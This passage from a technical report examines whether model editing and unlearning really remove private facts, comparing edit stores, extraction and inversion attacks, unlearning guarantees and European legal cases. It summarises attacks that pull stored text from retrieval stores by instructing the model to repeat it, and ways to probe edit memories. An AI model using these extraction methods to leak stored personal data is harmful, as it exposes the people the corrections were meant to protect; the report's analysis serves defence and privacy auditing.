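A memory-based editor leaves no difference in the base weights to analyse, but it keeps the record in a separate store, which may be easier to read:

| Editor | What the store holds | What someone who copies it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Edited questions and replacement answers as text | Everything in the entry, just by reading it |
| GRACE | Hidden states of edited questions, trained vectors and radii | The replacement answer and perhaps the question, with the model's help |
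| WISE | An edited copy of one weight matrix | No readable list, but the router can test guesses |
| In-context editing | Demonstrations that state the new fact | Everything in the demonstrations, just by reading them |

None of these designs has to store the original answer, but an operator could still store it by accident, for example by writing the correction "Dr Ruiz's number is not 555-0147".

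GRACE stores its keys as hidden states, so an attacker with the model can run candidate questions through the unedited layers and look for a match. KSTER, by contrast, has to reconstruct the keys' directions from a weight difference. Hartvigsen and colleagues also include the replacement answer's label in their description of a new GRACE entry. Without the label, an attacker could still insert the trained vector into the model and see which answer comes out.

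The codebook doesn't list every edited question, though, since some edits only widen the radius of an existing key.

WISE stores the edited matrix beside the original, so its files contain the before and after weights that KSTER requires. KSTER's formulas don't apply directly, because Wang and colleagues train the edited matrix by gradient descent, using random masks and unrelated questions that would blur the edit's trace. Two studies of other systems suggest some of the trace could survive. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reconstructs deleted text by searching for text whose training gradient points in the same direction as the weight difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the main directions of such a difference encode what fine-tuning added to a model, though it studies broad capabilities rather than single facts.

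A simpler way to search a WISE system also works for SERAC and GRACE. The scope test is meant to recognise edited questions, so an attacker with the files can run it on a directory of names and note which ones trigger it. False alarms limit this attack. If the test wrongly fires on 0.1% of 10 million names, the attacker gets 10,000 false leads.

### Reconstructing text from vectors

Several studies have gone further than checking guesses and rebuilt text directly from vectors. None of them tested an edit memory.

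Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different inputs to a transformer produce different hidden states, and give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input. They found no two inputs with the same representation in billions of comparisons on six models. A GRACE key could still be hard to read, because an input can be hard to recover even when it is the only one that produces a given vector. The attack in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses one vector for every token of the input, while GRACE stores a single vector for the whole question. That vector depends on all the earlier tokens, but recovering them from it alone is harder.

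Research on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector, is closer to that case. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) recovered full names from embedded clinical notes. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) removed the need to train a separate attack for each embedding model and reported leakage above 80% on a collection of company emails. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, roughly the length of a short correction. It reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly from one commercial model's embeddings, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

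If an operator replaced SERAC's text with embeddings, an attacker would therefore probably still recover many of the corrections. SERAC's counterfactual model needs the text anyway. Those percentages don't carry over to GRACE's keys, which come from inside a language model rather than from an embedding model.

### Getting stored text through queries

Users can sometimes extract stored text without access to the files. The best evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. In-context editing can work the same way. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) describes a standard version, IKE, that retrieves several passages about an edit for each question.

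*The Good and The Bad* (2024) described the basic attack on retrieval systems. One part of the query makes the system fetch certain documents, and another is an instruction for the model to repeat them. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) tried such an attack on 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with their own document stores. All 25 leaked stored text, 17 on the first query and the other 8 on the second. The attack extracted about 750 words per query.

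Extracting some text from a store is much easier than extracting all of it. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) say that existing attacks typically extract little of the data. They improve on these attacks by estimating which topics the store covers and varying the queries accordingly. But someone curious about Dr Ruiz needs only one entry, and a question about the doctor is the natural way to retrieve it.

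Attackers may also infer a hidden prompt that the model never repeats. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) reconstructs system prompts from several outputs, assuming the attacker also has the model's weights. The attack could apply to a service that runs a public model with private corrections in its prompt.

SERAC should be harder to attack this way, though none of these studies tested this. Its counterfactual model receives the stored correction as input, but it was trained to produce answers, not to follow instructions to print that input.

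### Signs of an edit in the answers

An edit can also be noticeable from the model's answers alone. Suppose a chatbot gives plausible phone numbers for nine doctors at a clinic but answers "I can't share that" for Dr Ruiz. The refusal protects the number but reveals that Dr Ruiz is a special case. Giving a switchboard number instead would attract less attention, unless all the other doctors have direct lines.

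Unusual confidence is another sign of an edit. Sun and colleagues tested a version of their prompt search on MEMIT edits that looked only at the edited model and picked the prompts with the lowest entropy. Once the subject was known, the right CounterFact prompt was in the top 20 at least 92% of the time. It ranked first for 31% to 37% of subjects, compared with about half when the attacker could also see the base model's output. Earlier experiments detected in-context edits from the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. A model can also be confident because a fact is well known, so a confident answer doesn't prove that the fact was edited.

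Response time might reveal a SERAC edit, because the small counterfactual model answers faster than the base model. Network delays could hide the difference, and an operator could remove it by delaying the faster answers.

Comparing answers before and after an edit gives stronger evidence. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) first showed that such comparisons can reveal whether a model's training data included a deleted record, sometimes better than attacks on a single model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses them to distinguish deleted records from retained ones and from those the model never saw. According to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), people who request deletions are in a good position to make these comparisons because they typically have access to the model before and after the deletion.

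Those three studies concern unlearning, but memory-based editing may make the comparison easier. Sun and colleagues found that in large batches of weight edits, the changes in the output overlap, which makes individual subjects hard to identify. An editor like SERAC leaves out-of-scope answers unchanged. If the service adds no randomness and the operator has changed nothing else, any altered answer indicates an entry in the editor's memory.

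### Protecting the store

Encryption protects the stored entries if a disk or backup is stolen. But the system must decrypt the entries, or keep them in some usable form, to match them against questions, so encryption doesn't stop an intruder on the running server or a user who extracts entries through queries. An operator who distributes the whole edited system must also include the key.

Hashing replaces text with a code that can't be directly reversed. Ordinary hashes change completely when one character changes, so they can't support the distance-based matching that SERAC and GRACE use for paraphrases. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions hashes for checking that the data in a deletion request was really in the training set, a task that calls for an exact match. An editor could instead hash only the person's name. But anyone who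 stole the stored hashes could hash 10 million names and look for matches, unless the hash also used a secret key stored elsewhere.

A more abstract trigger avoids listing people. A rule against giving out any private individual's phone number covers Dr Ruiz without naming the doctor, and because the same refusal applies to everyone, it doesn't reveal who complained. The system would have to recognise private individuals and would block some harmless requests. The rule also works only for information the operator is willing to withhold about everyone, so it wouldn't suit a request to remove one person's old conviction from a system that discusses other people's convictions.

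Storing a refusal instead of a replacement answer keeps that answer out of the store, but the entry still needs a trigger. If the trigger is "Dr Ruiz's phone number", someone who steals the store learns nearly as much as before, and outside users see a conspicuous refusal. Refusals protect the record best when they come with a general rule.

Restricting access helps against most of these attacks. The operator can treat stored vectors as confidential text, limit repeated queries, and avoid publishing weights from both before and after an edit. Liu and colleagues recommend showing fewer confidence scores and not caching partial computations from the deletion process, which can also leak information. They also describe an attack on unlearned models that uses only the top answer, so hiding the probabilities isn't a complete defence.

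Adding noise to stored vectors is less promising. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) found that attackers could recover text close in meaning to the original prompt from hidden states, even when added noise seriously damaged the model's output. That much noise would probably also disrupt GRACE's matching.

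## What security guarantees an editing method can offer

A better attack may succeed where an earlier one failed, so a guarantee for an edited model has to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Most proposed guarantees compare the system with a model that never saw the information, because an attacker can extract from such a model only what its other training data supplies.

### Four standards, from strongest to weakest

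The strongest standard is exact unlearning. Training involves chance, such as the random order of the data, so two training runs on the same data give different models. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, and let $M$ be a procedure that later removes the record $x$. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require the possible results to have exactly the same probabilities as if training had never included the record:

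$$M(A(D), D, x) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus x)$$

Retraining from scratch satisfies this by definition, and some simple models allow a shortcut. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the original method by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who introduced machine unlearning. The method works for models that depend on their training data only through a few sums. For example, a simple spam filter might only count how often each word occurs in spam. Subtracting one message's words from those counts gives exactly the filter that training without the message would have produced. The shortcut doesn't work for transformers, because each training step depends on all the steps before it.

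Certified removal allows a small difference from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require for every set $T$ of possible models that

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T)}{P(A(D \setminus x) \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

Suppose $T$ contains all models that give 555-0147 as Dr Ruiz's number, and a model retrained without that number would hit on it once in ten million times. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a model after removal may do so at most 1.11 times in ten million. A looser version adds a small constant $\delta$:

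$$P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(A(D \setminus x) \in T) + \delta$$

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The constant $\delta$ must be tiny, because $\delta = 0.01$ would permit a procedure that leaves the number intact 1% of the time.

Guo and colleagues achieve this for linear classifiers. A single update subtracts the record's estimated influence from the weights, and a random term added during training hides the remaining error. They also explain why it isn't enough for the weights to end up close to those of a retrained model. Suppose one weight is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. If a procedure shrinks this weight to 0.001, it is very close to its retrained value, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can still tell that the record was there.

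An output-level standard applies the same bound to answers instead of weights. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) states certified removal in this form. If $f_u$ is the system after removal and $f_r$ the retrained one, then for every question $q$ and every set $Y$ of answers,

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(f_u(q) \in Y)}{P(f_r(q) \in Y)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

A bound on the weights implies the same bound on the answers, but the reverse doesn't hold because weights can contain information that never appears in an answer. Small differences in the answers can add up over many questions, so a useful guarantee about the answers has to cover whole conversations.

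The weakest standard is a measured success rate, such as a limit on Patil and colleagues' AttackSuccess@$B$ for a named list of attacks. If an attack fails on all 300 randomly chosen facts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the same attack would succeed on at most about 1% of similar facts. Much of the evidence on unlearning consists of such measurements. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods with test questions about what the model should forget and what it should retain.

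### Why the final weights can't prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a regulator cannot verify a deletion by examining the finished model, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

Each step of ordinary training computes an average update from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. An operator who has kept the full training log can therefore replace every batch that contained the unwanted example with one that omits it and gives nearly the same update. The rewritten log looks like a valid record of training without that example, even though the operator hasn't changed any weights. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist for the usual training method, under assumptions they consider realistic, and produce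 them for standard models and datasets.

Even a complete series of saved models from the training run wouldn't distinguish the real log from the forged one, since both contain the same series. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim an operator can make is that they ran a particular removal algorithm under outside scrutiny. They suggest verifiable computation, in which an operator proves that a program ran as stated.

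This argument rules out proving a record's absence from the weights, but an auditor can still show that a fact is present. If a model outputs 555-0147 when asked for Dr Ruiz's number, rewriting the log doesn't make the number harder to extract. Thudi and colleagues also say that their result invalidates existing approximate approaches to unlearning. That is fair for definitions that only compare two sets of weights. But Guo and colleagues' definition concerns the removal procedure and all its possible results, and Thudi and colleagues accept that such certificates are rigorous as long as someone verifies that the operator ran the certified algorithm.

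*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise finds that definitions of unlearning that compare a model with a retrained one generally cannot be audited. It replaces that comparison with a test of statistical independence that an auditor can apply to outputs.

An auditor could easily check whether a memory-based edit left the base weights unchanged by comparing their checksums from before and after the edit. Matching checksums would confirm that the operator has removed nothing from the weights.

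### Memory-based editing fails the weight-level standards

Suppose an operator trains a base model on data $D$, which includes the page with Dr Ruiz's number, and then adds an edit memory. An attacker who has the files can ignore the edit memory, so any bound on the whole system must also hold for the base weights alone. Since the edit leaves those weights as $A(D)$, the bound becomes

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(A(D) \in T)}{P(A(D \setminus x) \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

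The formula no longer contains the removal procedure $M$, so the system meets the standard only if training met it before the edit. For exact unlearning, the page must have had no influence on the probabilities of the possible weights.

Training that satisfies this bound for every record is called differentially private. Guo and colleagues point out that a differentially private model needs no removal step, because it never memorised any single record. Bourtoule and colleagues consider this inadequate, since each record may still have a small influence and they require none. In practice, Guo and colleagues note, most models trained this way lose a lot of accuracy even with a large $\epsilon$.

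ROME and MEMIT change the weights, so the argument above doesn't apply to them. But their objectives never refer to a model retrained without the data, so the methods put no bound on how far the edited model is from one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers work up to mid-2026, concludes that none of the method families it reviews matches such a retrained model.

Certified removal is gradually moving beyond linear models. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites three papers from 2025 on certified unlearning for neural networks or for the kind of training objective they use. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) allows the certificate to fail for a fraction $\phi$ of datasets that are unlikely to occur. However, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) judged provable methods largely inapplicable to large language models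 because of the models' size and the running time required.

### When private weights could support a guarantee

An output-level guarantee is more promising for memory-based editing, but it's fairer to compare the edited model with a retrained model that has the same edit attached. A model retrained without Dr Ruiz's private number wouldn't have learned to give the switchboard number instead, so even a perfect edit would fail a comparison with the retrained model alone. If users can't tell the two edited systems apart, the answers reveal nothing that the base model learned from the removed data.

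Let $f$ be the base model, $f'$ the retrained model, $S$ the scope of the edit and $r(q)$ the replacement answer to question $q$. Four conditions are together sufficient:

- **Private weights.** Users see only the answers, and have no access to files, hidden states or response times.
- **No misses.** The scope test applies the edit to every question in $S$.
- **An independent replacement.** Both $r(q)$ and the scope test's decisions would be the same if the original answer had been different or the model had never learned it.
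- **No leak through related facts.** For every question outside $S$, $f$ and $f'$ give each possible answer with the same probability.

For a question in $S$, both systems then give $r(q)$. For any other question, they either both apply the edit by mistake or answer with $f$ and $f'$, which behave identically outside $S$. So no single question can distinguish the systems. A conversation can't either, because each new question can depend only on earlier answers, which were equally likely from both systems.

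SERAC comes closest to giving a replacement answer that is independent of the original, because neither its scope test nor its replacement answer uses the base model. The operator would still have to keep the private number out of the data used to train those two parts. The other editors' replacement answers depend on the base model's computation, so nothing ensures that they are independent of the original.

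No current scope test comes with a proof that it never misses. An operator can prove that GRACE applies an edit to every hidden state within a given radius. To rule out misses, they would also have to prove that every way of asking for Dr Ruiz's number produces a hidden state within that radius, but no formal definition covers all those ways. Checking every prompt isn't possible either, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens.

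A single miss can make the guarantee useless. If $f$ gives 555-0147 as its answer to one missed question 90% of the time and $f'$ almost never does, then for any modest $\epsilon$ the bound holds only with a $\delta$ of about 0.9. An operator could get a smaller $\delta$ by assuming that users' questions come from a fixed distribution, but that assumption fails when someone deliberately looks for a miss.

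An operator can prevent misses in two crude ways. The scope test can apply the edit to every question, but that makes the chatbot useless. Alternatively, the service can let users choose only from a fixed menu of questions, which the operator can check one by one. That may work for a clinic's booking system but not for a general assistant.

The condition on related facts is just as hard to meet. For instance, the base model might list every direct line at the clinic in response to a question that doesn't mention Dr Ruiz. Widening the scope to include such questions increases the number of questions the scope test must detect.

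### A fact has no clear boundary

Exact unlearning and certified removal both concern training records, which are easier to identify than facts. The private number might appear on the doctor's old web page, in a scanned directory and in a forum post. It might also follow from other information, for example if the clinic assigned consecutive numbers to its doctors in alphabetical order. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* points out more generally that the information to unlearn may not be confined to specific data points.

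An operator can therefore satisfy the strictest definition without helping Dr Ruiz. If the web page and the directory list the same phone number, a model retrained without the web page may still have learned it from the directory. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks from several friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and the one whose brick is in the castle asks for it back, the builder can return the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle alone. The friend may accept the substitute, but someone who wants a phone number forgotten won't accept a model that learned it from another source.

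A bound on the effect of a single record also weakens as copies accumulate. If each record can change a probability by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, then $k$ records together can change it by a factor of up to $e^{k\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one page can make the number at most 1.11 times as likely, but 30 pages can make it up to about 20 times as likely.

The operator could instead remove every document connected with the number. But a search for the exact digits would miss the alphabetical list, and removing everything about the clinic would delete a lot of harmless information. The guarantee therefore covers only the documents the operator finds.

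### Deleting from a datastore

External memory can provide real deletion if the fact was never in the weights. Guo and colleagues give the simplest case, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps its training examples in a list and labels a new input by finding the most similar ones. Deleting an example from the list leaves exactly the classifier that would have existed if the example had never been included.

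Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, apply this principle to text that is legally risky to train on. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain and openly licensed text, and put other text, such as copyrighted books and private emails, in a separate datastore that the model consults only when it runs. In their best version, the system finds stored passages similar to the current text, checks which token came next in each, and mixes this evidence with the model's own prediction:

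$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x)$$

Once the operator deletes a passage, it no longer contributes to the second term, and it was never in the training data behind the first term. This guarantee covers only the passage. The fact it states may still appear in other stored passages or in the training text, and Min and colleagues did not filter personal information out of that text.

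They tested deletion with the seven Harry Potter books, measuring how well the system predicted each book with and without the other six in the datastore. Average perplexity, where lower is better, was 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, compared with 17.4 for the model with no datastore. Removing the books took away 80% of the datastore's benefit, and the rest presumably came from unrelated books. The test measures how much the other books in a series help to predict one of them, so it doesn't show whether anyone could still extract a particular fact.

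The datastore narrowed the gap between SILO and Pythia, a comparable model trained on mostly restricted text. Across eight kinds of text that differed from its training data, SILO's average perplexity fell from 19.0 to 12.0, close to Pythia's 11.3. But searching a datastore of up to a billion entries made the system considerably slower.

### Models trained to look facts up

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) describes a way to keep individual facts out of a model's weights even when the training text contains them. Later papers call models trained this way limited-memory language models. An annotation model first marks facts in the text and copies them into a database, with entries such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. During training, the main model learns to request the entry and use the returned value. The training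 loss excludes that value, so the model isn't directly rewarded for memorising it.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, by deleting the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test found no significant difference between the system's answers and those of a model that had never seen the deleted material. Performance on everything else was unaffected. However, finding no significant difference is a weaker guarantee than a proven bound.

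The weights also still contain some factual knowledge. The next table compares two generations of these models with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. The newer design, from *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), searches with a hidden state instead of a written request. T-REx measures how well a model completes factual statements, PopQA measures how well it answers questions about lesser-known subjects, and FactScore gives the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

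| Model and test | Database on | Database off | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| Feldman and colleagues, PopQA | 46.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 34.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |

Both papers present the drop from the first column to the second as evidence that the knowledge has moved to the database. The comparison with the third column is less reassuring. On PopQA, for example, Feldman and colleagues' model without its database does almost as well as an ordinary model that was free to memorise. Some of the answers, such as a person's nationality, may be easy to guess, and testing a model that had never seen the facts would show how many. The model may have memorised others from sentences that the annotation missed.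 Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested deletion one fact at a time on the 382-million-parameter model from the 2025 work. They asked each question with the database intact, after deleting the fact and all its known aliases, and with retrieval switched off. Over 12,228 comparisons, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time without retrieval.

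That figure may understate what the weights contain. The setup encouraged the model to request a database entry, and with retrieval off the request returned "unknown", which the model may have used instead of answering from its weights. Feldman and colleagues blocked such requests, so their model had to answer from its weights. An attacker who has the weights could do the same.

Raeesi and Roed found a larger leak in the database itself. With retrieval on, the system gave the deleted answer 0.7% of the time when it used the original database of 54.6 million entries. In small databases built to make deletion difficult, this rose to as much as 13.6%. For instance, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the system found another entry stating that the government's seat is Washington, D.C. In the most difficult databases, accuracy was only about 33% before deletion,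 so roughly two-fifths of that accuracy remained afterwards.

An operator deleting Dr Ruiz's number would therefore also have to look for entries such as "clinic emergency contact → 555-0147". Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting entries that are similar to the target, or storing each fact once and having every alias point to it. Their system returned the closest entry even when nothing was a good match. Returning nothing then would probably reduce the leak, though they didn't test this.

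Operators can't add this kind of memory to an existing chatbot, because the model has to learn it during training. Someone also has to annotate the whole training text, and Feldman and colleagues' largest database has about 2.2 billion entries. These models are still small, with fewer than 400 million parameters in most tests. Feldman and colleagues also leave open how to update the database after further training.

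### Retraining on partitions, and filtering before training

SISA, a method from Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. It divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. When someone asks for a deletion, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained the record. SISA also divides each shard into slices, trains on them in turn, and saves a copy of the model before each one, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the record appeared.

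With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the much harder ImageNet dataset, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained model reduced the drop to about two points. Dividing the data into shards stops saving time once the number of deletion requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

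Facts that appear in many documents would erode these savings. If $m$ documents contain a fact and the operator assigns them at random to $s$ shards, the expected number of models to retrain is

$$s\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)^m\right)$$

With 20 shards, removing one document requires retraining one model, removing 10 requires retraining about 8, and removing 50 requires retraining more than 18. A chatbot built this way would also have to run all 20 models for every token.

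According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires that deletion requests not depend on models the operator has already released. People break this condition when they try a chatbot, find their own details and then complain. The paper restores a guarantee by choosing each shard independently of the others.

Filtering removes material before training, so it never affects the weights. This is the simplest way to meet the exact standard for the filtered documents, but the operator has to know in advance what to remove. SILO's results without a datastore indicate how much a very broad filter can worsen a model's predictions. Across 14 kinds of text, the model trained only on public-domain text and openly licensed software had an average perplexity of 17.3, compared with 11.4 for Pythia. The two were almost equal on legal documents, which the filter had kept, but on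 emails SILO scored 13.2 and Pythia 6.9. A filter that removed only private phone numbers would probably do far less harm, because it would leave nearly all the surrounding text.

### What each approach protects

In the table below, "guaranteed" refers to particular documents or database entries and assumes the operator carried out the procedure correctly. Tests can measure whether the fact survives elsewhere, but they cannot guarantee that it is gone.

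| Approach | Attacker can only ask questions | Attacker has the current system's files | Attacker also has the files from before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based editing | Measured only | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Weight editing (ROME, MEMIT) | Measured only | Measured only, with frequent recovery | Unprotected |
| Certified removal, where available | Guaranteed within $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ | Guaranteed within $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ | Unprotected |
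| Deletion from a SILO datastore | Guaranteed for the deleted passage | Guaranteed for the deleted passage | Unprotected |
| Deletion from a limited-memory model's database | Measured only | Measured only | Unprotected |
| Partitioned retraining | Guaranteed for the removed documents | Guaranteed for the removed documents | Unprotected |
| Filtering before training | Guaranteed for the filtered documents | Guaranteed for the filtered documents | Guaranteed, since no earlier version learned from them |

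An operator can combine several of these approaches. They could filter private numbers out of the training text, use a datastore for the numbers the service needs, and use a memory-based edit to stop a newly discovered leak until the next retraining.

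## How services, regulators and courts treat information that is blocked but retained

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial chatbots, so they can't read hidden states or reverse edits as researchers do in the laboratory. When a company stops its chatbot from saying something, the public learns about it from what users see and what the company tells journalists, regulators and courts. The cases below show how one large operator blocks information in practice and how far the law accepts a block as a remedy, but none includes a test of whether someone could still extract the blocked information.

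### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". A news report in the AI Incident Database says the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text already displayed and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that the chat then ended and users had to open a new one. A 404 Media reporter got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*). OpenAI soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* lists David Faber, Brian Hood and both professors among the names that still triggered it.

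OpenAI said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. A spokesman declined to discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

ChatGPT may have refused to write Hood's name because he threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, when he was an Australian mayor (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT had claimed that he was found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said that he had reported the bribes to the authorities and had never been charged with a crime. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this is the reason.

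The model began an ordinary answer and was cut off partway, which suggests that a separate filter on the text stopped it. If OpenAI had changed the weights so that the model avoided the name, the model would probably have finished its answer in other words. OpenAI's reference to a "tool" and the speed of the repair also fit this explanation.

The filter also seems to have matched the exact name rather than the person. Many users suspected that the block protected the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied having asked for it. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it began to type "David Mayer". A scope test like this misses a person who goes by another name and catches everyone who shares the listed one. According to another article in the AI Incident Database (2024), a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have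 used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

The error was also so conspicuous that users with no access to OpenAI's systems worked out several of the names on the list within days.

The episode doesn't show that the model had memorised anything private about these people, or that the false story about Hood was still in its weights. The "de Rothschild" answers were not a leak, because they contained public information about someone who hadn't asked for protection. To test the block on Hood's name, someone would have had to describe the bribery case without naming him and see whether ChatGPT still accused the man who reported it.

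### Complaints about false personal details

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to erase or correct errors without delay. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken this rule, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because correction wasn't possible.

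OpenAI could block ChatGPT from displaying any of the man's personal details but couldn't remove only the birth date, according to Verdict's *ChatGPT hit with GDPR complaint*. Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* quotes noyb's summary of the reply, in which OpenAI said blocking all information about him was the only way to keep the error from appearing. noyb asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply with the law and impose a fine, heise online's *ChatGPT* reported.

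OpenAI's position is partly right. If it meant that no narrower measure could stop the wrong date under every wording, the research on scope tests supports it. But there are technical alternatives to an all-or-nothing block. An editor such as SERAC can store a correction for a single question and leave the rest of a person's details alone. The correction could say that the date is unknown, so the operator wouldn't have to collect the real one. Some wordings would still get past the correction, but some would also get past a block on a name.

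Erasure may also be the wrong remedy for this kind of error. The complaint stated that the man's date of birth wasn't available online, so the model had probably guessed it. A model retrained without any pages about him might guess again, so even exact unlearning, the strictest standard of deletion, might not resolve the complaint.

In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. ChatGPT had since begun to search the web for information about people and no longer made this claim. noyb argued that this wasn't enough, because a company can't hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to adjust the model itself.

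By then, the Austrian authority had passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025.

noyb's argument depends on whether the weights hold personal data at all. If they do, a block on the output leaves the company still processing the false information. If they don't, the false statement comes into existence only when the model answers, and preventing that answer might be all the law can ask.

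### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous can keep and run it without further duties under that law. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024).

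The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, even using methods that yield only probable answers. The likelihood of obtaining such data by asking the model questions must also be insignificant, and the developer has to demonstrate both with evidence, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists attacks to consider, including membership inference, which works out whether a person's data was in the training set, and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from the model.

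These two tests roughly correspond to white-box and black-box access. A name filter or a memory-based edit can reduce what people learn by asking the model questions, but it can't improve the result of the first test because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

Weight edits can also protect far better against rephrased questions than against a reading of the model's hidden states. In one of Patil and colleagues' tests, after the model was edited to give false answers, rephrased questions recovered few of the original answers, but reading the hidden states recovered almost all of them. A developer who reported only the first result would badly mislead the regulator.

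Keeping the weights private reduces the number of people who could attack them. But the GDPR's definition of anonymous information takes into account the means reasonably likely to be used by the organisation holding the data, as well as by outsiders, so a company's own means still count when it hosts the model instead of releasing the weights. A regulator might still decide that the company is unlikely to attack its own model, so private weights could help the company pass the first test but wouldn't guarantee it.

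"Insignificant" has no numerical threshold, and a very low attack success rate is hard to prove from a sample. If a model were trained on one private detail about each of a million people, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would expose 10,000 people. To prove a very low rate, a developer would need very large tests, a range of strong attacks, or one of the formal guarantees that so far exist mainly for simpler models.

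If a model fails the tests, the GDPR applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for keeping it and has to respond when people ask for corrections or deletion. Failing doesn't make the model illegal. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* notes that developers can rely on their legitimate interests as a basis for training if they pass a separate three-step test.

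### GEMA v OpenAI: lyrics in the weights

Copyright law raises a similar question, because a copyright holder may object to a copy of a text inside a model even if the model never displays it. Two European courts ruled on this question in November 2025.

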